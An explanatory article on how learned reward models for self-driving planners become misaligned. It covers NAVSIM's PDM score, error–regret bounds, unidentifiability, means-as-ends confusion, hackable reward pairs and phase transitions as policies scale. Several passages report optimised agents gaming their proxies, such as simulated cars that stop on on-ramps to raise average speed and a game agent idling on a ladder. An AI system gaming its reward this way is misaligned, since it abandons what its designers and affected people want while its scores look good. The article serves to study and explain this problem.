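# Reward misalignment in learned reward models for driving

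## What is a learned reward model, and when is it misaligned?

A learned reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that gives a piece of behaviour a numerical score for how good it is. Self-driving car developers use these models because good driving is hard to write down as a formula. They fit the model to recorded driving, to people's comparisons of manoeuvres or to the output of an existing test, and then train or steer the car so that its driving scores well. The model is misaligned when its ranking of behaviours differs from what the designers and other road users want, so that bad driving can receive a high score.

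A car on a slip road has to join a motorway while a lorry approaches in the nearest lane. The car can speed up and enter ahead of the lorry, brake and enter behind it, or stop at the end of the slip road. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns camera images, speed and route into such a choice. Many recent policies output a trajectory, which is a sequence of positions, headings and speeds for the next few seconds. Engineers call such a policy a planner.

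A reward assigns a number to each step of the drive, and the return is the sum of those numbers over the whole trajectory. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) write the reward as R(s, a, s′), where s is the situation, a the action and s′ the situation that follows. A policy's value is its average return over all the trajectories it produces. Suppose the designers award 1 point for each second of forward movement, deduct 2 for a second of hard braking and deduct 100 for a crash. Over four seconds, entering ahead of the lorry without incident returns 4, and braking to enter behind it returns 2. A crash after three seconds returns −97. A policy that always goes first and crashes once in a hundred merges averages 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 97 = 2.99, which is more than the cautious policy's 2. Hardly anyone would accept that crash rate, although none of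 the three reward values looks absurd alone. Knox and colleagues recommend calculating the crash risk at which two options have the same average return, which here is about one crash in fifty merges.

Imitation learning needs no reward because it trains the policy to copy demonstrations, such as recordings of people joining motorways. Its usual loss measures distance from the human path, so it penalises an error towards a nearby lorry as much as an equal error away from it. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen et al., 2025) illustrates this weakness with emergency braking, where stopping late can cause a collision but stopping early is usually harmless. Small copying errors also accumulate until the car reaches situations that few demonstrations contain.

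Reinforcement learning instead has the policy try out manoeuvres, usually in simulation, and adjusts the policy to favour those with a higher return. Current practice often combines imitation and reinforcement learning. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that first learn by imitation and are then refined in a second stage, which it calls post-training.

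In reinforcement learning, the difficulty shifts to specifying the reward. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms of hand-written driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. They find that common progress terms, based on distance travelled or speed, still reward a car that is moving away from its destination. Some qualities are hard to capture in rules at all, such as Yang and colleagues' examples of whether a lane change is natural and whether a yield is well timed. Whether the merging car left the lorry driver a comfortable gap is another, and a learned reward model attempts to learn such qualities from data.

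### Three ways to learn a driving reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from demonstrations. If most drivers on a slip road brake and join behind the lorry whenever the gap is tight, the method looks for a reward under which that choice scores higher than the alternatives, and such a reward will put a high value on gap size. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) classes inverse reinforcement learning as a variant of imitation learning because both use the same data.

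Inferring a reward from people's choices requires an assumption about how those choices relate to what people value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a theoretical result by Skalse and Abate that a method tolerates no error in this assumption if it treats demonstrators as perfectly optimal. The "Boltzmann" model, in which people choose better options more often but not always, tolerates a fair range of errors.

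A reward can also come from pairwise comparisons. A rater looks at two trajectories and picks the better one, which is often easier than demonstrating the manoeuvre or grading it on a scale. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, fitted a driving reward in this way to the choices of two raters, using 200 scenarios in which a collision was imminent. Their model adds up the reward over each trajectory and applies the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons:

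P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

R(A) and R(B) are the model's total rewards for the two trajectories. Let A be the merge behind the lorry, with a total of 2.0, and B the merge ahead of it, with 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a rater will choose A is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's answer, which is 0.20 if the rater picks A and 1.70 if the rater picks B. After a choice of B, the next training step lowers R(A) and raises R(B).

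The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so totals of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability. A high Bradley–Terry score therefore shows only that the model ranks a merge above merges with lower scores, not that the merge is safe.

The remaining method is to regress the reward onto an existing metric. Developers run the metric on many trajectories and train a network to reproduce its scores. The network is useful because it works from sensor data, while the original metric usually needs information that a car on the road does not have, such as the exact position of every other vehicle over the next few seconds. *IRL-VLA* (2025) presents such a network, a "Reward World Model" that predicts the nine parts of a driving benchmark's score. The "IRL" in the title stands for inverse reinforcement learning, but the network's training minimises the error against metric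 scores.

*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to predict seven labels for each trajectory. A simulator supplies five of the labels, a rule that compares endpoints supplies the sixth, and a much larger vision-language model supplies the seventh by judging whether the trajectory is legal.

### NAVSIM and the PDM score

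The metrics behind both reward models come from NAVSIM, a public benchmark built on recorded drives. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced it with about 103,000 training and 12,000 test samples, after filtering out scenes where a car could do well by holding its speed and heading.

In closed-loop evaluation of a driving planner, each action changes what the planner sees next. For example, if the merging car brakes, the next images show the lorry further ahead. In open-loop evaluation, the planner makes one plan from a recorded moment, and the evaluator scores that plan against the recording. Open-loop tests take little compute and use real sensor data, but Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* that these tests do not check whether a planner can recover after drifting off the recorded path.

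The first version of NAVSIM is close to the open-loop end. The planner receives one set of observations and commits to a four-second trajectory. A simulated controller drives the car along it while every other vehicle repeats its recorded motion, so the lorry will not brake for a car that cuts in. Yang and colleagues class this as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score, named after a rule-based planner that used the same kind of scoring:

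PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

| Part | What the evaluator checks | Values | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | Whether the car hits something through its own fault | 0 for a road user, 0.5 for a static object, otherwise 1 | Gate |
| DAC, drivable area compliance | Whether the car stays on the drivable surface | 0 or 1 | Gate |
| EP, ego progress | Distance along the route, as a share of what a reference planner could safely cover | 0 to 1 | Weight 5 |
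| TTC, time to collision | Whether the car keeps a safe time margin, assuming at each step that it holds its speed and heading | 0 or 1 | Weight 5 |
| C, comfort | Whether acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within fixed limits | 0 or 1 | Weight 2 |

Suppose the merge behind the lorry passes both gates, achieves 0.8 of the possible progress and earns full marks for time margin and comfort. Its score is 1 × 1 × (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 12 = 11 / 12, or 0.917, which papers usually print as 91.7. A merge ahead of the lorry with full marks for progress and comfort but too small a time margin scores 7 / 12, or 0.583. Any plan that leaves the road scores 0. On the standard test set, human drivers average 94.8 and a baseline that holds its speed and heading averages 20.6.

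*S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to a table's averaged columns, because the evaluator scores each scene and then averages the scores. For the constant-speed baseline, applying the formula to the averaged parts gives 17.9 instead of the true 20.6.

NAVSIM's second version uses an extended score, EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16. It adds gates for driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC), adds a lane-keeping term (LK), and replaces the single comfort term with two, history comfort (HC) and extended comfort (EC). The score omits a penalty when the human driver committed the same violation in the same scene. Its two-stage form multiplies the score for the recorded scene by a weighted average of the scores for synthetic follow-up scenes, with the most weight on scenes that start nearest to where the first plan ended.

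Both scores are proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for good driving. *NAVSIM* cautions that a high PDMS does not always mean a high closed-loop score. Cao and colleagues compared a reduced version of EPDMS with closed-loop scores for 83 planners. Single-stage scoring accounted for about 70% of the variation in closed-loop scores, and two-stage scoring for about 80%. That correlation is good for comparing planners, but an individual planner could still do well on the benchmark and badly in a closed loop.

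### Training signal and trajectory scorer

Developers use a reward model in two ways. The first is as a training signal, where the model scores the trajectories a policy tries and reinforcement learning changes the policy to produce more of the high-scoring ones. Chen and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter planner against their reward model and raised its PDMS from 80.8 to 82.2.

A reward model used as a trajectory scorer runs while the car drives and doesn't change the policy's parameters. The planner proposes a set of trajectories, the scorer rates each one, and the car follows the highest-rated one. Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, also use the scorer to improve the plan. Their method samples variations around the planner's proposal, keeps the best-scoring ones, and repeats the process around those. The same reward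 model can also be used for both training and scoring. *RAPiD* (2026) describes a critic, trained on a variant of the PDM score, that guides the planner's training and later chooses the best of several trajectories at deployment.

Yang and colleagues' survey describes roughly how common each use is but gives no counts. They divide post-training into distillation (learning from a stronger teacher), preference-based alignment (learning directly from preferred and rejected pairs), reinforcement learning and test-time refinement. They describe reinforcement learning as the most developed of these, and test-time refinement as less explored in driving than in language models, largely because a moving car leaves little time for extra computation.

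That description covers refinement added to a finished policy, and it understates how often a scorer chooses the final trajectory. Xu and colleagues observe that the strongest end-to-end planners, which map sensor data directly to a trajectory, already propose candidates, score them and return the best. The winning entry in the 2024 NAVSIM challenge, which drew 463 submissions from 143 teams, worked this way too. Scoring at driving time is therefore routine among leading research planners, while using the scorer to search for better trajectories is newer.

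Yang and colleagues also classify the rewards themselves, by how developers construct the signal:

- Rule-based and metric-derived rewards turn collisions, progress and smoothness into a number, and often use PDMS or EPDMS as it stands. The survey calls them widely used on standard benchmarks.
- Learned reward models include critics, preference models and vision-language evaluators.
- World-model-coupled rewards first predict how the scene would unfold after an action and then score the prediction.
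- Counterfactual rewards compare a trajectory with nearby alternatives, which helps when failures are rare.
- Reasoning-quality rewards apply to policies that explain themselves in words, and penalise, for instance, an explanation that does not match the action.

The categories overlap. The reward model in *IRL-VLA* is learned, but its labels are EPDMS values, so the learned reward also omits whatever the EPDMS rules leave out. Other planners train directly on PDMS, which has its own flaws as a target. One of these planners is NoRD, which *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) examines along with other systems.

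### When a reward is misaligned

The true objective is what the designers and those affected want from the driving, and nobody writes it down in full. A reward is misaligned when it ranks behaviours differently from the true objective, so that optimising it can favour unwanted behaviour. Knox and colleagues conclude that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as its metric. *DriveTTO* (2026) similarly notes that optimising against an imperfect learned scorer can raise the proxy score without improving the driving. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises while the driving gets worse.

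The definition is about ranking, so a reward can have the wrong values and still lead to the right choice. If a scorer gives two merges 0.9 and 0.6 when the correct scores are 0.7 and 0.4, the car still picks the better one. The definition also depends on whose wishes count, so a reward that suits a passenger in a hurry may be misaligned for the lorry driver. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among the stakeholders, and note that the weight given to each may differ between vehicles and regions.

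Misalignment can enter at three points, which roughly correspond to collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimising the policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts failures by these steps.

The labels may miss the true objective. Chen and colleagues describe a fork where the route requires the car to merge right into a side road. A plan to continue straight takes the car the wrong way, but existing metrics score it highly because the car hits nothing and breaks no rule. A network that reproduced those scores perfectly would make the same mistake, and more data with the same labels would not help. Chen and colleagues instead added a label for following the navigation command. Human labels have faults too. In a study by Mbrice and colleagues, the two raters systematically departed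 from the written rules that the car was supposed to follow.

A reward model may also fit sound labels poorly. On a test set of 5,000 samples, the reward model of Chen and colleagues predicted the collision label correctly 80.6% of the time and the drivable-area label 81.2% of the time. It did better than every larger model they tested. Errors on these two labels can have a large effect on the score because both are gates in PDMS. If the model wrongly passes a plan that leaves the road, the plan can score 0.917 instead of 0.

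Finally, optimisation may produce trajectories unlike those on which developers measured the reward model's accuracy. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in. A scorer trained on ordinary merges has no basis for rating a car that overtakes the lorry on the hard shoulder, but it will still return a score, which may be high. Xu and colleagues found that scorers trained on a fixed list of trajectories were accurate on that list and much less accurate on other trajectories. Better labels for the old trajectories, or a closer fit to them, would not reveal the problem. Developers have to test the model on the behaviour that optimisation produces, or keep the policy close to what they have already tested.

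Two other failures can look like reward misalignment to an observer. One is a perception failure, in which the car pulls out in front of the lorry because the policy did not detect it. The reward may be sound and would have scored the collision at 0. Engineers can check by giving the policy the lorry's true position. If the car then waits, perception was at fault.

The distinction is less clear when the reward model also depends on cameras. Chen and colleagues' model receives only the current front view, which would not show a lorry coming up from behind. If a reward model rates a merge highly because the lorry is missing from its input, the reward is wrong for that merge, and the fault counts as a misfit even though its cause is perceptual.

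A policy that fails to optimise a sound reward can also look like reward misalignment. Yang and colleagues explain that after imitation learning, a planner tends to stay close to the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a manoeuvre that the planner never tries. If all the sampled trajectories earn similar rewards, training also has little signal to learn from. Scoring the bad behaviour and a good alternative with the same reward helps to distinguish the two problems. The reward is at fault if the bad behaviour scores higher, but if the good alternative does, training failed to find it.

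Mbrice and colleagues included such a check in their experiment. In one condition the correct answer was always to stay on course, and the policy learned it reliably, which showed that the training procedure worked. In the other condition the policy had to minimise casualties, and it chose the prescribed action in only 42.5% of test scenarios. Accuracy rose substantially when they removed the human feedback and trained on the simulator's own reward, which suggests that the learned reward, not the optimiser, caused the failure.

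## Why can a reward model that fits its data well still favour the wrong behaviour?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on recorded data, which weights each behaviour by how often it occurs. An optimiser picks the behaviour with the highest score, however rare it was in the recordings. If the model scores a rare bad behaviour too highly, the optimiser can therefore pick it, even though the error barely affects the average.

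Suppose a reward model scores the trajectories in a large driving log. In 99.9% of them the car drives normally, and the model correctly gives each one its true value of 0.9. In the other 0.1% the car cuts a bend by crossing the grass verge. These have a true value of −10, but the model scores them 1.0, perhaps because the shortcut makes good progress. The error is 11 on these trajectories and 0 on the rest, so the mean absolute error is 0.001 × 11 = 0.011. A planner that picks the highest-scoring trajectory crosses the verge whenever it can. Its regret, the true value it loses compared with the best available choice, is then 0.9 − (−10) = 10.9, almost a thousand times the average error.

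More test data of the same kind would help little. A random sample of 1,000 trajectories has a 37% chance of containing no crossings, and in a larger sample the crossings would still barely affect the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the problem as a distribution shift that the optimisation causes.

### When a small error does guarantee low regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) uses the term "error–regret mismatch" for when a reward model has low expected error on its data, yet a policy optimised against it has high regret. The paper proves that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, however small, some data distributions allow a mismatch.

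A simplified version with a finite list of trajectories shows why both results hold. Let E be the mean absolute error, and suppose that every trajectory on the list makes up at least a share p of the data. The optimiser picks the trajectory with the highest score. If that trajectory is worse than the best one, the model must have overrated the first, underrated the second, or both, and the true gap between them cannot exceed the sum of those two errors. Each error contributes at least p times its size to the average, so the two together cannot exceed E / p. Therefore:

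regret ≤ E / p

In the verge example, the limit on regret is 0.011 / 0.001 = 11, just above the actual regret of 10.9. To guarantee a regret below 0.1 with the same data, developers would need an average error below 0.0001.

The second result comes from reversing the argument. If a behaviour has regret L and makes up a share p of the data, a model that is right about everything else can favour it with an average error of little more than p × L, because it only has to score that behaviour slightly above the best one. If the log contained one verge crossing in a million, a model with an average error of 0.000011 could still lead to the same disaster.

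The guarantee thus depends on coverage, meaning how often the data contain each behaviour the policy could choose. A car can follow infinitely many trajectories, and almost none of them appear in any log. For an unrestricted planner, p is effectively zero, so the limit is meaningless.

### What regularisation changes

One response is to restrict the planner. Regularisation adds a penalty for moving away from a base policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. A common penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. With this penalty, the trained policy produces each trajectory with a probability proportional to

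(base probability) × e^(β × score)

where β is the optimisation pressure, and a higher β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the base policy crosses the verge 0.1% of the time, as in the log. At β = 10 the trained policy crosses it 0.27% of the time, and the average true value slips from 0.889 to 0.870. At β = 100 it crosses 96% of the time, and the average falls to −9.5. The penalty limits the damage while it is strong, but it does not correct the score. Here even light pressure does harm, because the only distinction the model draws between trajectories is a mistaken one.

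*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound for this setting on regret measured with the penalty included. The bound is β/2 times the variance of the model's errors on the labelled data, times a coverage factor that compares how often the optimised policies produce an output with how often the labelled data contain it. In the verge example at β = 100, verge crossings are 957 times as frequent under the trained policy as in the log. The bound is then about 5,800, while the actual regret is about 10.5. The bound is therefore useful for ruling out high regret when it is small, but a large value does not show that anything will go wrong.

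Work on language models suggests collecting labels on the outputs that optimisation is likely to favour. In one theoretical example, a base model has one good output and 100 rare bad ones that the reward overrates. The bad outputs together make up 0.1% of what the model produces. A theorem from this work implies that even with 71,000 labels on the base model's ordinary outputs, a strongly optimised model can still give bad answers at least a tenth of the time. About 1,540 labels are enough if developers sample each output according to the highest probability that the optimised model could give it under any plausible reward. "Plausible" here means close to the current reward model, an assumption that developers usually cannot verify.

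Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from correlation instead of error. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. They then prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations. The χ² term measures how much more often the new policy visits particular situations and actions than the base policy did. With r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the formula guarantees a true improvement until χ² reaches about 5.3. With r = 0.5, the guarantee holds until χ² reaches about 1.3.

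One experiment used a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. The proxy reward was average speed, which correlates with short journey times when people drive normally. The optimised policy stopped its cars on the on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while everyone behind the stopped cars waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. With the best-performing penalty for departing from the situations and actions seen under the base policy, it rose to −1,150.

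The penalty's effect also depends on what it measures. Language model developers usually penalise differences in the actions chosen at each step, but Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no such penalty can guarantee a true improvement in general. For example, a driver who steers slightly further left at every moment takes nearly the same actions as before but still ends up off the road. In their insulin-control experiment, penalising action differences failed to beat the base policy, while penalising differences in the situations reached improved on it by about a third. Both penalties worked in the traffic simulator, though.

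A trajectory scorer can only choose among the planner's proposals. If 0.1% of proposals cross the verge, a scorer that picks the best of 64 will have a crossing available 6% of the time, and will choose it. With 1,000 proposals, that rises to 63%. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of candidates times the reward model's typical error. The reward model's own scores don't show this. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that when the same reward model judges the comparison, the best of N candidates beats a random one with probability N/(N + 1), even as regret grows.

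### Different rewards that fit the same data

Enough labels on verge crossings would remove the verge error, but unidentifiability remains even with unlimited data, because several rewards can fit the data equally well and differ elsewhere. Suppose nearly every driver in a set of recordings joins the motorway behind a lorry. A reward that favours a large gap could explain this, and so could one that favours following a large vehicle. On an empty motorway, the second reward would make the car wait for a lorry to follow.

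Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which differences each kind of data leaves open and which of them matter. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is harmless, since it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. So is potential shaping, which replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

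Here Φ assigns a number to each situation, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose there is no discounting and Φ is 3 on the motorway and 0 elsewhere. The car gains 3 points when it joins the motorway and loses 3 when it leaves, so the extra terms cancel over the journey.

The shaping terms cancel only if the journey is complete. A four-second plan that ends on the motorway keeps its 3 points of shaping reward, while a plan that waits on the slip road gets none. If the true reward is 2 for waiting and 0 for a risky merge, the shaped reward is 2 for waiting and 3 for the merge. Shaping that is harmless when training on whole drives can therefore make a scorer rank short plans wrongly.

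Other differences between rewards are harmless only while each outcome stays as likely as it was in the data. Suppose a tight merge goes smoothly nine times in ten and forces a lorry to brake once in ten. One reward gives 0 to both outcomes. Another gives 1 to the smooth merge and −9 to the forced braking, which also averages 0. Demonstrations cannot distinguish these rewards, even under the Boltzmann model of imperfect drivers. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), such demonstrations determine the reward only up to potential shaping and redistribution across outcomes that leaves the average unchanged. On a busier road where lorries have to brake three times in ten, the first reward still averages 0 but the second averages −2.

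Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can be severe when a reward is learned in one environment, such as a simulator, and used in another, such as real roads. Wherever the new environment responds differently to the car's actions, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can take any average value. This result applies to rewards that depend on the situation after the action, such as R(s, a, s′).

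Demonstrations from perfect drivers contain even less information about bad driving. Such drivers never cross the verge, so the data barely constrain the reward there. Comparisons can cover bad driving too, but a ranking alone doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than another. In the earlier example, where the merges are worth 4 and 2 points, raters may agree that a crash is worse than either, but crash values of −10 and −1,000 both fit that ranking. With a 1% crash risk, the aggressive merge averages 3.86 points under the first value and −6.04 under the second, so whether it is worth taking depends on which value the model learns.

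Much of this ambiguity does no harm in practice. Skalse and colleagues find that, in a fixed environment, most kinds of data determine the reward well enough to compute an optimal policy, though noise-free rankings are an important exception. But they assume unlimited data and people whose behaviour exactly matches the learning method's model of them.

### Treating means as ends

People often like a situation because of what it leads to. A rater watching a short clip may prefer the car that has reached the end of the slip road and lined up with the motorway lane, because it is about to merge. If the reward model treats that preference as a judgement of the situation alone, it rewards the car for being lined up. This confuses reward, which is what a situation is worth in itself, with value, which includes the rewards likely to follow.

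Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much damage this confusion can do with an example that has three states:

| State | True reward per step | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | "Move" reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε; otherwise the policy remains here |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | "Move" leads to the terminal goal; "stay" remains here |
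| Terminal goal | M | The policy returns to the common state |

M is large and ε is small, so the terminal goal is valuable but the policy can reach it only occasionally. A policy that always moves spends an average of 1/ε steps in the common state and one step in each of the others. It earns M − 1 per cycle, or (M − 1) / (1/ε + 2) per step. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 99 / 102, or about 0.97.

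Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal x instead of −1. A policy that keeps moving earns (M + x) / (1/ε + 2) per step under the learned reward, and one that stays at the instrumental goal earns x. Staying is better when

x > εM / (1 + ε)

With the same numbers, the threshold is 0.99. A reward of 1 for the instrumental goal, a hundredth of the reward for the terminal goal, is therefore enough to keep the policy at the instrumental goal permanently. Its average true reward is then −1, the lowest any policy can achieve. The threshold falls as ε shrinks, because a rarer terminal goal adds less to the average. Even slight confusion between reward and value can have the same effect, as it does in this example when the learned reward is 97.9% true reward and 2.1% value.

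In driving, the terminal goal could be a completed merge and the instrumental goal could be waiting at the end of the slip road, ready to merge. Waiting delays everyone, so its true reward is negative, but the car can keep doing it. A merge happens once, and a long stretch of ordinary motorway driving follows before the next one. If the reward model gives a small reward for each second spent ready to merge, the car may collect more reward by never merging. Marklund and colleagues identify the two conditions that cause this: the states with high reward are hard to revisit, and some state with high value but below-average reward is easy to stay in.

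Standard preference learning can produce a reward model that fits its data well but favours the wrong behaviour. It assumes that raters judge a clip by the sum of the rewards within it, but raters may also count the rewards they expect after it ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that if raters do this when comparing single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward equals the value function, apart from a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

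Rewarding a policy for doing what a person would do on the way to the goal can help if the reward follows potential shaping. The model would then reward the car for becoming ready to merge and subtract the same amount when it stopped being ready, so the two would cancel. A model that instead rewards the car for every second it stays ready can favour waiting over merging.

A similar failure occurred in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of the confusion to be too strict for real systems. The waiting car is also an illustration, and how often driving rewards have this flaw has to be measured.

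### Hackable reward pairs

A developer might hope for a proxy that is imperfect but safe, in the sense that raising it never lowers the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that such proxies hardly ever exist. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

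where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. In other words, the rewards disagree strictly about which of the two policies is better.

Suppose merging ahead of a lorry, merging behind it and stopping have true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and learned rewards of 4, 3 and 0. Both rewards rank the three choices in the same order, but the pair is hackable because they can rank policies in opposite orders. A policy that always merges behind has a true average of 2, while one that merges ahead 60% of the time and stops 40% of the time has a true average of 2.4. Their learned averages are 3 and 2.4, so the worse policy scores higher.

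The general proof relies on a policy's average return being a weighted sum of rewards, where each weight is how often the policy takes a given action in a given situation, with later visits discounted. When a policy can choose actions at random with any probabilities, small changes to it can shift these frequencies in every direction the environment allows. If two rewards rank all policies identically, their returns increase in the same direction. If the directions differ, some small shift raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other, so the pair is hackable. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs that include a trivial reward, which gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly free of randomness, does not help, because small shifts in every direction are still possible.

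Skalse and colleagues prove that safe, imperfect proxies exist when the set of policies is finite, which leaves gaps between them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of that theorem, which fails if the visit frequencies of all the policies lie on a single line. The theorem is of limited use to developers because it proves that some safe proxy exists without showing that a particular learned reward is one.

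Hackability is also a poor guide to where training will end. In the example with three merges, always merging ahead earns the highest average under both rewards, so a perfect optimiser would reach the right policy even though the rewards rank some other policies differently. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise criticises hackability for not showing whether the resulting policy performs well or badly. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment.

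None of these theorems shows how often the problem occurs. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give one of the few estimates, based on 30,400 data points from small artificial environments such as grids and trees. They generated pairs of true and proxy rewards at random and optimised the proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. This figure cannot serve as an estimate for cars, because driving rewards are not random and roads are far more complex than grids.

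## Does stronger optimisation make the misalignment worse?

Stronger optimisation often makes a flawed reward more harmful, and the harm can appear abruptly. Optimisation is stronger when the search for high-scoring behaviour covers more possibilities, for example because training lasts longer, the policy's network is larger or the penalty for deviating from a base policy is weaker.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, blood glucose control and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, paired each with a true reward, and trained policies on the proxy alone. Their largest policy networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as their smallest, depending on the environment.

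| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Type of error | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of journey time | Ontological | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, abruptly |
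| COVID-19 | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies. With four of those five, it fell sharply at a particular network size, a drop that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

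### The cars that never merged

One of the abrupt cases is the on-ramp failure from the previous section, which Laidlaw and colleagues later used to test their penalties. The policy controls only the acceleration of its own cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The policy observes the positions and speeds of its own cars and of the cars directly ahead of and behind them. The true reward favours short journeys and gentle acceleration, but the proxy replaces journey time with average speed.

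Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The proxy reward was average speed, which can be higher when a car stops. For example, if 20 cars are on the motorway at 30 metres per second and one car merges from the ramp, slowing everyone to 27, the average is 27. If that car stops on the ramp instead, the average is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6. Stopping gives the higher proxy reward, even though the people in the stopped car never reach their destination.

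Using average speed as the proxy is an ontological error, in which the proxy represents the right concept with the wrong quantity. In a misweighting error, the proxy includes the right quantities but gets their relative importance wrong. For example, a reward that penalises lane changes too little can favour a car that weaves through traffic to save a few seconds. In a scope error, the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its motorways may push congestion onto local streets.

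One of the two misweighted traffic rewards led to an abrupt failure and the other did not, so the type of error did not determine the outcome.

### Why the true reward rises before it falls

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall with geometry. Like the proof about hackable rewards, their explanation uses the discounted frequency with which a policy takes each action in each situation. The full list of these frequencies, called the policy's occupancy measure, is a point in a space with many dimensions. The points for all possible policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. The policy at each corner never chooses at random.

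Because the return weights each reward by its frequency, a reward function corresponds to a direction in the space, and the return rises steadily in that direction. Let θ be the angle between the proxy and true reward directions, ignoring any differences that no policy can affect. At θ = 0, the two rewards rank all policies identically. When θ is below 90°, a step straight in the proxy's direction raises both returns.

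Training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the polytope, because no policy can take an action less than zero times. It must then move along that face, which can lower the true reward. In the merging example, a policy might first raise the average speed by removing needless braking, which also shortens journeys. Once it has removed all needless braking, the only way to raise the average further may be to stop merging.

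A two-dimensional example shows when sliding along a wall lowers the true reward. Suppose the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward is 50°, and both reward vectors have length 1. Inside the polytope, each unit of movement in the proxy's direction adds 1 to the proxy and cos 50°, or 0.64, to the true reward. Suppose the path then meets a wall whose perpendicular is 30° from the proxy's direction, on the same side as the true reward. Each unit of sliding along the wall adds 0.5 to the proxy but changes the true reward by −sin(50° − 30°), or −0.34. If the perpendicular were 70° from the proxy's direction, each unit would add 0.94 to the proxy and 0.34 to the true reward.

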